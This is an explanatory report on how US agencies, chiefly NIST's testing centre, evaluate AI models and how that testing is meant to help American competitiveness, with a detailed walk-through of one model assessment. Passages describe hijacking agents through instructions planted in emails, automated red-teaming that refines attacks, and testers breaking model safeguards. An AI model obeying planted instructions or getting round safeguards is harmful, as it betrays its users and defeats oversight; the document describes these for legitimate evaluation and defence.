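# How the US government tests AI systems, and what the testing does for American competitiveness

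## What are government AI testing programmes, and who runs them in the United States?

In government AI testing programmes, public bodies examine what AI models can do, how they fail and how easily someone could misuse them. Several agencies share this work in the United States. The best-known tester is a small centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The centre has had three names since 2023. Intelligence, energy, defence and purchasing officials also take part in the testing. Most of it depends on AI companies' consent, because no federal law requires developers to submit models for testing before public release.

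An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how secure it is. For example, in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, whose test period opened in August 2026, developers volunteer models that can interpret images, and NIST tests them on material from quantum science, genomics and public safety that the developers have not seen. NIST keeps the data private because a model trained on the test items could score well by memorising the answers.

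A benchmark is narrower. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A few hundred mathematics problems with an answer key would qualify. So would the image tasks just described, since NIST (2026) promised in the programme's road map to give entrants common data, metrics and scoring.

In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail or misbehave. Staff at the testing centre red-teamed AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. They built a copy of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of realistic files and tried to hijack agents working there, according to slides for NIST's advisory committee (NIST, 2026). In a hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, to try to make the agent obey them instead of its user.

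A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI's newest models are examples, and NIST also uses the term in its slides for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

### Measuring, setting standards and licensing

Public debate about "testing AI" often confuses three different activities. Measuring a model means finding out how it performs. Setting a standard means writing down how a model should perform, or how testers should measure it. Licensing means requiring an official's approval before a model can be released.

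Car and drug regulation show how measurement differs from binding standards and licensing. Garance Burke compared AI with cars in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, shares the results with the public and sets binding national safety standards. Drug regulation adds licensing, because a company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

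The federal government measures AI systems and gives advice on AI. In April 2026, for example, the testing centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. That summer, NIST sought comments on an advisory framework called TEVV-Athlon (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. NIST's standards are usually voluntary too. In one pilot project, its staff write "zero drafts", early texts on subjects such as the documentation of AI models, and then work with stakeholders to submit them to the organisations that issue technical standards.

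The US government's testing programmes deliberately exclude licensing. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up classified tests of models' hacking ability and a voluntary scheme for early government access to models. The order also ruled out any reading that would authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise described the order's cybersecurity provisions as an expansion of voluntary oversight.

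A company can still release a model that does badly in a federal evaluation. But the result may lead the developer to fix the weakness, or a federal agency to buy a different product. The centre shares findings in confidence with its partner companies so that they can make such fixes.

### Who tests what

| Body | What it tests | Main use of the results |
|---|---|---|
| The US testing centre at NIST (now CAISSI) | American and foreign frontier models: hacking, biology, chemistry, general ability and resistance to attack, all unclassified | Advice to developers and agencies; some public reports |
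| Information Technology Laboratory at NIST | AI systems of many kinds, including image analysis and the detection of machine-made content | Research, testing methods and voluntary standards |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Hacking ability of advanced models, on a classified benchmark | Deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" |
| Energy Department and its national laboratories | Nuclear, chemical and biological risks | Expertise for the government's national security work |
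| Defense Department | AI for military use | Decisions about what the armed forces can rely on |
| General Services Administration | Models on offer to federal agencies, with the testing centre's help | Purchasing |

NIST's testing centre concentrates on the most capable models and on national security and foreign competition. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory does a much wider range of work, most of it more relevant to hospitals or manufacturers than to intelligence agencies. NIST traces its expertise in the field back more than 40 years. The laboratory's stated mission is to strengthen trust in AI and speed its adoption through measurement science, guidance on testing, and standards. One of its programmes, NIST GenAI, tests systems that generate text, images or video against systems that try to detect such content.

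The NSA is the government's signals intelligence service and part of the Defense Department. Its director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model's hacking ability passes the threshold that makes it a covered frontier model under Trump's June order. Classifying the tests avoids telling attackers which skills the government worries about, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the threshold. In August 2026, the White House finished the voluntary framework that goes with these tests but did not release it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

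The Energy Department's role is less visible to the public. NIST's slides list the department as a member of a joint task force but do not describe any tests it runs. The testing centre's list of priority risks covers cybersecurity, biology and chemistry but does not mention nuclear weapons. Judging whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon requires knowing the right answers, and the people who know them work largely at the department's national laboratories.

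That task force is called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. The centre chairs it, and the other members in March 2026 were the Energy, Homeland Security and Defense departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. They pool specialists for evaluations and pass the findings to security officials. This suits the centre, which has few staff and could hardly keep its own experts on every kind of weapon.

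The Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, approaches AI as a user. In a June 2026 memorandum, Trump told agencies to ensure that nobody, including a supplier, can disable, degrade or modify without prior approval an AI system that troops depend on, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security. Reliability in that sense depends on contracts and control as well as on a model's test scores.

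The General Services Administration buys goods and services for the rest of the government. It signed an agreement for the testing centre to support evaluation at the purchasing stage for USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to AI models. NIST lists the agreement among the centre's announcements.

### One centre, three names

The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*, the United States and Britain each created such a body during the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. A few days earlier, President Joe Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the institute as an office for understanding and defining the risks of AI and advising on how to reduce them. Its staff drafted guidelines for developers,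 experimented with hijacking AI agents, and worked with their British counterparts to test a model before its release. The Commerce and State departments also hosted the first meeting of an international network of similar institutes, in San Francisco.

Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he took office in January 2025. The institute kept its name until 3 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The centre stayed inside NIST. The title of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls it "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science".

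Observers immediately disagreed about how much had changed. In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, argued that the core mission had survived under a new name and that its survival reflected support from both parties.

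The later record suggests that MacKenzie was closer to right about the tests and Carvao about their purpose. Much of the technical work continued. In slides from March 2026, NIST credits CAISI with the hijacking experiments of January 2025, which the staff had published five months before CAISI existed. The centre kept testing models for dangerous abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, and kept working with the British institute.

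The largest addition was the assessment of Chinese models, which appears on NIST's list of the centre's announcements only after the 2025 change. These assessments cover several DeepSeek models and then two from the company Z.ai, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The White House had called for this work in America's AI Action Plan, a strategy of July 2025, including checks on whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points. In the same plan, it told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. That is also a change of substance, because it narrows the risks that federal guidance covers.

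Besides looking for dangers, the centre took on the goal of spreading American AI. When its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented its focus areas in March 2026, the first was to support AI adoption throughout the US economy. Others were to track competition with China and to shape conditions abroad in favour of American AI. By then, NIST was also co-hosting discussions of what holds back adoption in health care, finance and education, to plan evaluations that might lower those barriers.

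On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". As a result, by early November CAISI had taken its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Outside the government, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The federal usage is far broader and would include a spam filter. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), super intelligence (SI) under the order includes AI as the law already defines it, meaning a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that people set. Existing laws,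 regulations and contracts keep the old term unless someone amends them. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, but only Congress can write it into statute.

The substitution in the centre's official mission was literal. In June 2025, NIST described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems (NIST, 2025). The current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has the same sentence with "SI" in place of "AI". Elsewhere on NIST's website, the change left grammatical errors such as "an super intelligence testing and evaluation (T&E) program". Some federal agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

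The current page gives the centre six duties, and only some of them are testing:

- It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".
- It assesses how capable American and adversary systems are, how widely foreign systems are in use, and how international competition stands.
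- It looks for security flaws and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave.
- It works with other parts of NIST on security guidelines and helps industry to develop voluntary standards.
- It coordinates evaluation methods and tests with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies.
- It represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and works for US dominance of international standards.

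The word "demonstrable" directs staff towards harms that a test can show now rather than more speculative ones, although "such as" leaves the list open. The last duty is the biggest change from 2023, because an office that began as one of several safety institutes now has instructions to resist some of the rules that other governments might write. The international network of institutes still exists, but it has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

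On 24 November 2026, after the change of vocabulary, the centre asked for public comment on a draft guide to measuring uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) uses the term "SI-driven uplift", but it is about the AI that people already use. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had also been asked that autumn to report informally to an office of the White House, a more consequential change than the new vocabulary.

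## How is government testing supposed to help American companies compete?

The Trump administration's case for testing depends less on the companies that build AI than on the businesses that might use it. Economic growth and new jobs ultimately come from the uses of a technology, according to *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House's official summary of its July 2025 strategy. In the full text, archived by AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House argued that the bottleneck was slow adoption, particularly in large, established organisations, rather than a lack of models. Health care and other critical sectors hesitate partly because they distrust or misunderstand the technology, face complex regulation and lack clear standards for managing the risks.

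Testing is one of the proposed remedies. Under the heading "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem", the White House suggested that regulators might in time use evaluations to apply existing law to AI. It asked NIST to write guidelines for federal agencies to run their own evaluations. NIST was also to develop the science of measurement with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, which funds academic research. The department and the foundation were to pay for testbeds, where AI could be tried out in controlled but realistic conditions, in fields such as farming and transport. The testing centre, then called CAISI, was to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods.

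A separate passage on national security covers the most powerful models. The White House reasoned that because America leads in AI, the dangers in American frontier models probably indicate what adversaries will soon have. It told CAISI to work with developers to find out whether their models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Neither passage includes an estimate of how much adoption, revenue or security the testing would bring.

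According to NIST's slides, CAISI's aims in March 2026 included adoption at home and abroad, competition with China, secure deployment of American systems, and protection of those systems from adversaries. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory said it aimed to position the United States "to dominate in the AI technical standards arena".

### Five ways a test might help

Economists often justify public spending on measurement by arguing that some tests are needed by a whole industry but no single company will pay for them. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) made this argument about software that searches text in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*. A company that builds a large, careful test set pays for all of it, even though its competitors also benefit. Companies therefore build too few of these tests, or each company tests in its own way and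 nobody can compare the results. A government can solve this by paying for one test that every company can use.

It is doubtful that private money for AI tests falls short in 2026. NIST lists METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, and the data company Scale AI among the partners whose agreements give CAISI access to private benchmarks. So the government gets tests from the private sector as well as supplying them. Any shortage is probably worst in subjects with few paying customers. *Toward Reliable AI, from the Bottom Up*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for funding benchmarks across the many uses of AI, including one that would draw on the expertise of university international relations departments.

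The administration mainly emphasizes that testing can help companies adopt AI. A factory manager choosing between two AI systems for spotting defects may have only the vendors' word for how well each works. If an independent test showed that one system misses 2% of defects and the other 9%, the manager could buy sooner and with less fear of a mistake. In December 2025 NIST announced $20 million for two centres with the nonprofit MITRE, one for manufacturing and the other for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. The centres will develop both AI tools and evaluations. Paul Dabbar, the deputy commerce secretary, said that AI could make American manufacturers more competitive.

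This argument depends on the assumption that buyers hold back mainly because they cannot judge quality, but they may have other reasons. The White House's own list of obstacles includes complex regulation, which a test score does not remove, and a hospital may have nobody who can connect a new system to its old records. Honest testing will also sometimes give buyers a good reason to wait.

Companies also benefit from adopting AI regardless of who made the model. An American factory that gains confidence in AI may choose a Chinese open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In comments on the plan when it came out, Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, judged that Chinese open-weight models were ahead of American ones in both capability and use (CNAS *Noteworthy*, 2025).

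Standards could help American companies in foreign markets more directly. Suppose a ministry abroad will buy only AI systems that have passed a particular security test. If the test is based on American practice, American vendors will have the paperwork ready, while their competitors may have to rework their products. The White House worried about the reverse, and complained in the plan that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

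This works only if other governments want an American standard. Vivek Chilukuri, who directs the technology programme at CNAS, saw a tension between publicly calling for American dominance and hoping that allies will build on American technology, because foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud providers. They also have a reason to reject a standard that visibly favours American products, but if the standard is neutral, Chinese and French companies can meet it too.

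Tests of rival models are mainly useful to officials. Knowing how far behind Chinese developers are, and in what areas, helps the government judge whether its export controls are working. Chilukuri argued that the United States had no standing ability to make such comparisons, because the intelligence agencies analyze AI abroad, the Commerce Department analyzes it at home, and they rarely combine their work. CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek and other Chinese models provide some of the missing comparisons.

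But model scores are a narrow basis for judging a competition. Testers can usually examine only the models that a rival releases, and they learn little from the scores about the rival's chips or customers. The White House seems to have recognised this, because in the plan it also asked for intelligence on foreign AI projects and for comparisons of how widely each country's security agencies use AI.

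A warning is also useful only if someone acts on it. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) audited the plan's 103 recommendations as of late August. It found that CAISI was publishing evaluations, but it found no public evidence of how agencies used them in purchasing, critical infrastructure or other decisions. It suggested that the industry's own confusion about what benchmarks are good for might explain the gap.

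Testing may also prevent a disaster that would set back the whole industry. Janet Egan, also of CNAS, compared AI to nuclear energy, where a couple of major incidents undermined decades of progress. Egan argued that public support for AI is already fragile, and that a large incident could stall innovation and weaken American leadership. A company that causes such an accident would bear only part of the harm, because its competitors would lose customers too. The government therefore has a reason to look for flaws even where companies do their own testing.

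CAISI's staff built an automated red-teaming system that generates attacks on a model, improves the promising ones and measures how much effort a successful attack takes. NIST says that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt.

A developer benefits from learning of a weakness before criminals do. But government testing provides this benefit only if it finds serious flaws that the developer would have missed and the developer then fixes them, which a voluntary scheme cannot guarantee. Outsiders can seldom check whether either happens, because the centre shares its findings with companies in confidence. Testing may also delay a release. Even so, finding flaws early looks like the best competitive argument for testing frontier models, because a flaw reported in private helps the American developer without helping its rivals.

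### The Text Retrieval Conference

NIST has run shared tests of software for decades, and economists have estimated the return on one of them. In the early 1990s, the largest document collection commonly used to test search software held about 12,000 documents, and companies doubted that techniques that worked on small collections would work on real archives. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid Donna Harman of NIST to assemble a much larger collection, and she persuaded the agency to let others use it. The first Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), in 1992, offered about 750,000 documents.

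Each test collection contained documents, queries and human judgments of which documents were relevant to each query. Researchers could then calculate a system's recall, which is the share of the relevant documents that it finds, and its precision, which is the share of the documents it finds that are relevant. If 50 documents are relevant to a query and the system returns 40, of which 30 are relevant, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. The groups met at a yearly workshop to compare what had worked and what had failed.

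Search software improved quickly in those years. Rowe and colleagues report that one team tested successive versions of search systems on the original 1992 collection and found that most had improved significantly by 1997. The team's own system got 20% to 25% better each year at one of the main tasks. Some of the research reached the market. Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, based the search engine Inktomi on a formula that another Berkeley researcher had published at the conference. IBM wrote that insights from taking part had helped improve its products, according to other NIST slides.

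In 2008 NIST hired RTI International, a research institute in North Carolina, to assess the programme's economic impact. Previous studies of NIST programmes had asked users how much time and money they had saved. But many users of this programme could not say what they would have spent without the conference, and some said their research would have been impossible without it. Rowe and colleagues therefore used contingent valuation, a technique from environmental economics that asks people how much they value something with no market price, such as clean air. Their online survey asked each respondent whether the conference's resources had contributed at least a given sum in value to the organisation's research. The next sum was higher if the respondent answered yes and lower if the answer was no.

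The survey used this formula to set the sum:

(M + N × R × V × P) × X

- M is roughly the fee for joining a consortium that supplies language data: $200,000 for a company and $20,000 for a university.
- N is the number of search researchers in the organisation.
- R is the share of those researchers whose work the respondent knew well enough to answer for.
- V is the yearly cost of one researcher, about $146,000.
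- P is a percentage that began at 50% and moved up or down with the answers.
- X is the number of years for which the organisation had used the conference's resources.

A respondent answering for all ten researchers at a company with ten years of use would have seen an opening figure of about $9.3 million.

The American organisations that answered put the total value at $105 million in 2009 dollars. RTI then used research budgets to estimate the benefits to those that had not answered, which brought the total to $153 million. The programme's funders had spent $29.0 million. One sentence in the RTI report gives $41.7 million instead, but the report's cost tables support the lower number. Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) also put public support at about $29 million.

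Money received earlier is worth more, so RTI converted all costs and benefits to 1991 values at a discount rate of 7% a year. The costs were $15.9 million, including what participants spent on attending. The benefits came to $53.3 million, or $80.7 million with the estimate for organisations that had not answered. Each dollar of cost therefore brought $3.35 or $5.07 in benefits, which a NIST speaker later rounded to $3 to $5.

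These figures are uncertain, even though they are given to two decimal places. RTI recruited respondents through the mailing lists of the conference and a professional society, and Rowe and colleagues concede that people who had benefited were probably more likely to answer. The valuation question followed a list of ways the organisation might have been worse off without the conference, which may have raised the answers. Rowe and colleagues also acknowledge that an opening figure in the millions can have the same effect.

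The estimate also depends heavily on just 28 respondents from private companies, which accounted for $90 million of the $105 million. RTI also assumed that nobody else would have created a similar programme if NIST had not, though it thought another agency, American or foreign, might eventually have done so.

However, the ratio leaves out the benefit to people who only used a search engine. RTI calculated that without the conference Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching the web between 1999 and 2009, but it considered the inputs too subjective to convert those hours into dollars. The programme very probably paid for itself. But RTI measured its value to American research organisations, which does not show whether they gained ground on foreign competitors.

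### Speech and face recognition

DARPA and NIST had already used shared tests for speech recognition. From the late 1980s DARPA paid several research groups to work on the same tasks, and NIST gave them the same recordings and scored their transcripts. The usual score was the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly inserts, divided by the number of words actually spoken. Early tests used sentences read aloud, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Later ones used newspaper text, news broadcasts and telephone conversations.

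NIST's tests were still useful in 2016, when Microsoft researchers announced that their speech recognition system made no more errors than professional transcribers, about 5.9% of words, on telephone calls from a test NIST had run in 2000. But DARPA's grants and faster computers also drove progress in speech recognition, so it is hard to say how much the scoring contributed. Foreign groups also did well on the tests, and Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI were among the leading entrants in the 1990s.

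Face recognition is a better check on the competitiveness argument, because there NIST tests commercial products from all over the world. Vendors send in their software, and NIST runs it on millions of photographs they have not seen and publishes the results. In a 2018 round with 127 algorithms, the best software failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014. NIST attributed the gain largely to deep neural networks. Researchers elsewhere had developed that technique, so the tests were not the main source of the improvement, though they may have encouraged vendors to compete.

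Many of the winners in NIST's tests were foreign. In 2017, Yitu, a Chinese company, and NTechLab, a Russian one, won the prizes in a contest NIST ran for a US intelligence research agency. A high ranking in a US government test is good advertising anywhere in the world. In 2019 the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, restricted exports to Yitu and two other Chinese companies that had entered NIST's tests, SenseTime and Megvii, over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

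### Why general-purpose models are different

A search engine in 1995 did one job, and people could mostly agree on whether it had done it, but a general-purpose model writes code, answers medical questions and books travel, and no single score covers all of that. The methods for testing AI models are also newer. NIST built its text conference on a procedure that Cyril Cleverdon had developed in England in the 1950s, while LawAI, a research group on law and AI, said in its comments on the Action Plan that the science of evaluating what AI systems can do is still in its infancy.

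The test collections that the government can give away may make a bigger difference. Among Americans in the RTI survey, 85% of those who had used the conference's test collections called them very important to their research, while only 55% of those who had attended the workshops said the same of the workshops. Three-quarters of the American respondents had published papers using the collections, and nearly half had used them for tasks that the conference never studied.

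Testers now often have to keep their questions secret, because published questions can easily end up in a model's training data. The results of a secret test can still inform buyers and officials, but researchers cannot build on the test as they could if it were public.

Companies also learn less from one another's failures now. Participants at the conference openly discussed which techniques had not worked, and some avoided whole lines of research as a result. CAISI's agreements with frontier developers instead provide for sharing results confidentially. CAISI comes closest to the old approach when it publishes some of its methods. These include code for testing whether attackers can hijack an agent, according to NIST.

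A small public testing programme may also struggle to keep up with large companies. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist at the time, credited the conference with reviving research on search, but told RTI that its influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s because its document collections had not kept up with those the search companies were using. The estimated yearly benefits fit this account, falling from a peak of $14.0 million in 1998 to $8.5 million by 2009, although Rowe and colleagues suggest that the growth of personal computing and the internet explains the peak. Today's frontier developers resemble Google in 2005 more than a university laboratory in 1992, and they can build large tests of their own.

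### Public tests help foreign companies too

Anyone can use a published test, and one company's use doesn't limit another's. Of the 246 respondents to RTI's survey who said where they worked, 153 worked for foreign organisations. RTI excluded them when it calculated the return, which makes sense for a study of benefits to the United States, but the result doesn't show how much of the benefit went abroad. NIST (2011) described the conference's research as "precompetitive" and said that it shared the results openly. Chilukuri raised a similar problem with the Action Plan's push for more public scientific data, which foreign laboratories can use too.

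The spending can still be worthwhile if foreign companies benefit equally. If a test saves an American company $5 and a foreign one $5, Americans are better off, although neither company has gained on the other. Politicians who talk about competitiveness often confuse making Americans better off with helping American companies gain on foreign ones. The host country may also gain a little more than the others, because it chooses the tasks and its universities train people on them. In the RTI survey, 84% of the American academics thought taking part in the workshops had improved their graduate students' job prospects.

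NIST could exclude foreign companies, but its tests would then be less useful to Americans. If a face recognition ranking left out Chinese or French products, an American airport could not use it to find the best system, and foreign buyers would have little reason to care about it. The government can keep more of the advantage in the United States if the work is confidential anyway, such as when testers find a security flaw in an American model or write an assessment only for American officials.

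### What the government adds to private testing

Companies, universities and nonprofits already test AI models, so the case for a government programme depends on what they cannot do for themselves. CAISI relies on these organisations. According to NIST, by March 2026 it had agreements with METR, the research organisation RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio and several universities, and more than 290 organisations took part through a consortium.

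Classified knowledge is the clearest example. Egan argued that the private sector alone lacks the intelligence about threats that it needs to protect AI companies from spies and saboteurs. The same applies to testing. A biologist at a nonprofit can check a model's answers against published research. But if a foreign weapons programme has failed for years at one step, only someone with access to the intelligence would know that a model's help with that step matters most.

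A government tester also has no product to sell. Scale AI, by contrast, has sold training data to developers while publishing rankings of their models, and a nonprofit that depends on companies for early access has a reason to stay on good terms with them. But the government isn't neutral either. CAISI's aims included winning foreign markets for American AI, so a buyer in Brazil or Indonesia might reasonably discount its verdict on a Chinese competitor.

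The government's advantage over a private evaluator is that it can combine access with secret knowledge, by letting people with security clearances attack a model that the public cannot yet use. Under the centre's agreements with three frontier developers in March 2026, its staff could examine models before and after release. The companies also waived their terms of service so that the staff could try to break the safeguards that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. But companies grant this access voluntarily and could offer much the same to a private evaluator, so access alone gives the government little advantage.

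## How do government evaluators measure what an AI model can do?

The government's published evaluations rely heavily on automated benchmarks. A program gives the model a few hundred tasks, another program scores the answers, and the testers work out how far to trust the scores. In January 2026 CAISI released voluntary draft guidance on these tests, NIST AI 800-2, mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft has three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, though they may suit an organisation that is short of time, expertise or money.

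CAISI went through all of these stages when it evaluated GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the set-up in enough detail to follow the whole evaluation.

### Choosing what to measure

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's capabilities, resistance to attack and safeguards, and compared it with earlier American and Chinese models. For the capability tests, it used versions of the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models without their system-level safeguards, which are the filters around a model that block dangerous requests. With the filters on, a blocked request would have counted as a failure, making a cautious model look less capable than it was. For the safeguard tests, CAISI used the public versions.

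A hacking score from the capability tests is therefore a poor guide to how much help a criminal could get from the public product. It may also slightly understate the model's ability, because the refusals developers train into the model itself stayed on during the tests.

### Choosing the tasks and keeping some private

Some of CAISI's tasks came from outside researchers. SWE-bench Verified contains real bugs from 12 popular open-source software projects. The model gets the code and a description of the bug, and has to fix the bug. GPQA-Diamond consists of science questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. To test hacking skills, CAISI used 285 difficult puzzles from a teaching platform at Arizona State University.

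CAISI also built its own test, PortBench, in which the model has to rewrite a working program in a different programming language. Hidden tests then check whether the new version works. This kind of task is convenient because the original program defines the right behaviour, so nobody has to judge the quality of the answer.

An evaluator who picks benchmarks after seeing the results can make a model look better or worse than it is. CAISI guarded against this in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by committing to its benchmarks in advance. CAISI reported that on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model looked about as capable as American models that were two months old, while on CAISI's it resembled one that was eight months old.

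CAISI keeps PortBench private, but testing can expose the questions if a model runs only on outside servers, because the evaluator has to send them there. The ARC Prize Foundation, which supplied CAISI with a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, calls the set "semi-private" because a few outsiders may have seen it. CAISI reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, but it downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on servers it controlled, so it never had to send its private tasks to the Chinese developers.

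Private tasks also have a drawback, because outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. CAISI publishes scores on public benchmarks alongside the private ones, so other testers can try to reproduce the public results. It also ran two public tests for which Z.ai had reported scores, and its results matched Z.ai's, which suggests that CAISI had set the model up properly.

### Setting the tools and the budget

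Many of the tasks require an agent, so the testers have to decide what tools it gets and how long it can work. A scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools. CAISI used a simple one from Inspect, a testing package from the UK's AI Security Institute. The model decides on a step, runs a command, reads the output and repeats the process until it submits an answer or uses up its budget.

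CAISI set the budget in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. An agent had one million weighted tokens for each PortBench task or hacking puzzle and half a million for each SWE-bench task. CAISI calculated the weighted total like this:

weighted tokens = output tokens + 0.23 × unique input tokens + 0.02 × total input tokens

Total input is usually far larger than unique input, because an agent rereads the record of its work at every step. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 different tokens, and its total input, including rereading, reaches 20 million. Its weighted total is 692,000 (200,000 for output, 92,000 for unique input and 400,000 for total input), so it can keep going. The weights resemble developers' prices, which are usually highest for output and lowest for repeated input.

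A fixed token budget makes comparisons between models fairer, but the score then measures only what a model can do within that budget. A model that needs three million tokens to break into a system will fail a test that allows fewer, even though a well-funded attacker could easily pay for the extra tokens.

Small choices in the set-up also affect the results. CAISI tends to report lower scores on SWE-bench Verified than other evaluators do, and attributes this to differences in instructions, scaffolds and budgets. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a short prompt that Z.ai recommends, although the prompt mainly specifies how the answer should be laid out. A difference of a few points between two evaluators' scores may therefore come entirely from the set-up.

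Evaluators do not yet have a common method for testing AI agents. In July 2026, the international network of testing institutes published a guide to automated evaluations, NAAIMES (2026). The guide leaves out agent tests because they raise extra problems, such as how to design scaffolds and the sealed-off environments in which agents work. It refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and other documents for advice on these problems.

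### Scoring the answers

Scoring is easy when a question has one right answer, as in a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers. For software, a program can run the model's code against a set of tests and count how many it passes. Short written answers are harder to score because two correct answers can use different words. For one of its science benchmarks, CAISI had another language model decide whether each answer was correct. This is quick and cheap, but the grading model can make mistakes. NIST lists automated scoring among the topics the centre plans to study.

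CAISI also used model graders to judge whether GLM-5.2 had complied with dangerous requests. In biology, the graders scored whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct. A model that invented a procedure would have scored as badly as one that gave a correct procedure, even though the correct one is much more dangerous.

To measure how well a model resists hijacking, testers need to choose attacks as well as a real attacker would. CAISI took 31 publicly known attacks, found the one that worked best on each model in a set of practice scenarios, and then measured how often it succeeded in new scenarios. Using the same scenarios for both steps would have overstated the success rate of an attack that did well in the practice scenarios by luck.

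### Putting every model on one scale

Percentages from different benchmarks are hard to combine, because 60% on a difficult test may be a better result than 90% on an easy one. CAISI combines them with Item Response Theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. In its simplest form, the theory has one formula:

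chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here exp is the exponential function. If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the chance of success is one half. The chance approaches 1 as ability rises above difficulty, and 0 as ability falls below it. CAISI gives the same formula in the appendices to its DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 reports as p = σ(θ − δ), where θ is ability, δ is difficulty and σ is the function above.

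CAISI has to estimate models' abilities and tasks' difficulties because neither can be observed directly. It records how each model did on each task, then uses a computer to find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. A task is rated hard if even strong models fail it, and a model is rated strong if it solves hard tasks. For the DeepSeek report, CAISI used 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and gave equal weight to each of five subject areas so that a subject with many questions could not dominate.

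With this method, models do not all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough. CAISI could therefore include older benchmarks that no longer appear in its main tables, and estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on the full set of hacking puzzles after running only some of them.

CAISI reports a model's ability in points and calls the scores "Elo," after the chess rating system that uses the same scale. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report describes the scale as 400 points for ten times the odds of solving a task, so 200 points roughly triple the odds. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that solves a certain task half the time has odds of 1 to 1. If it gains 200 points, its odds become about 3.2 to 1, and it solves the task about 76% of the time. If it gains 400 points, its odds become 10 to 1, and it solves the task about 91% of the time.

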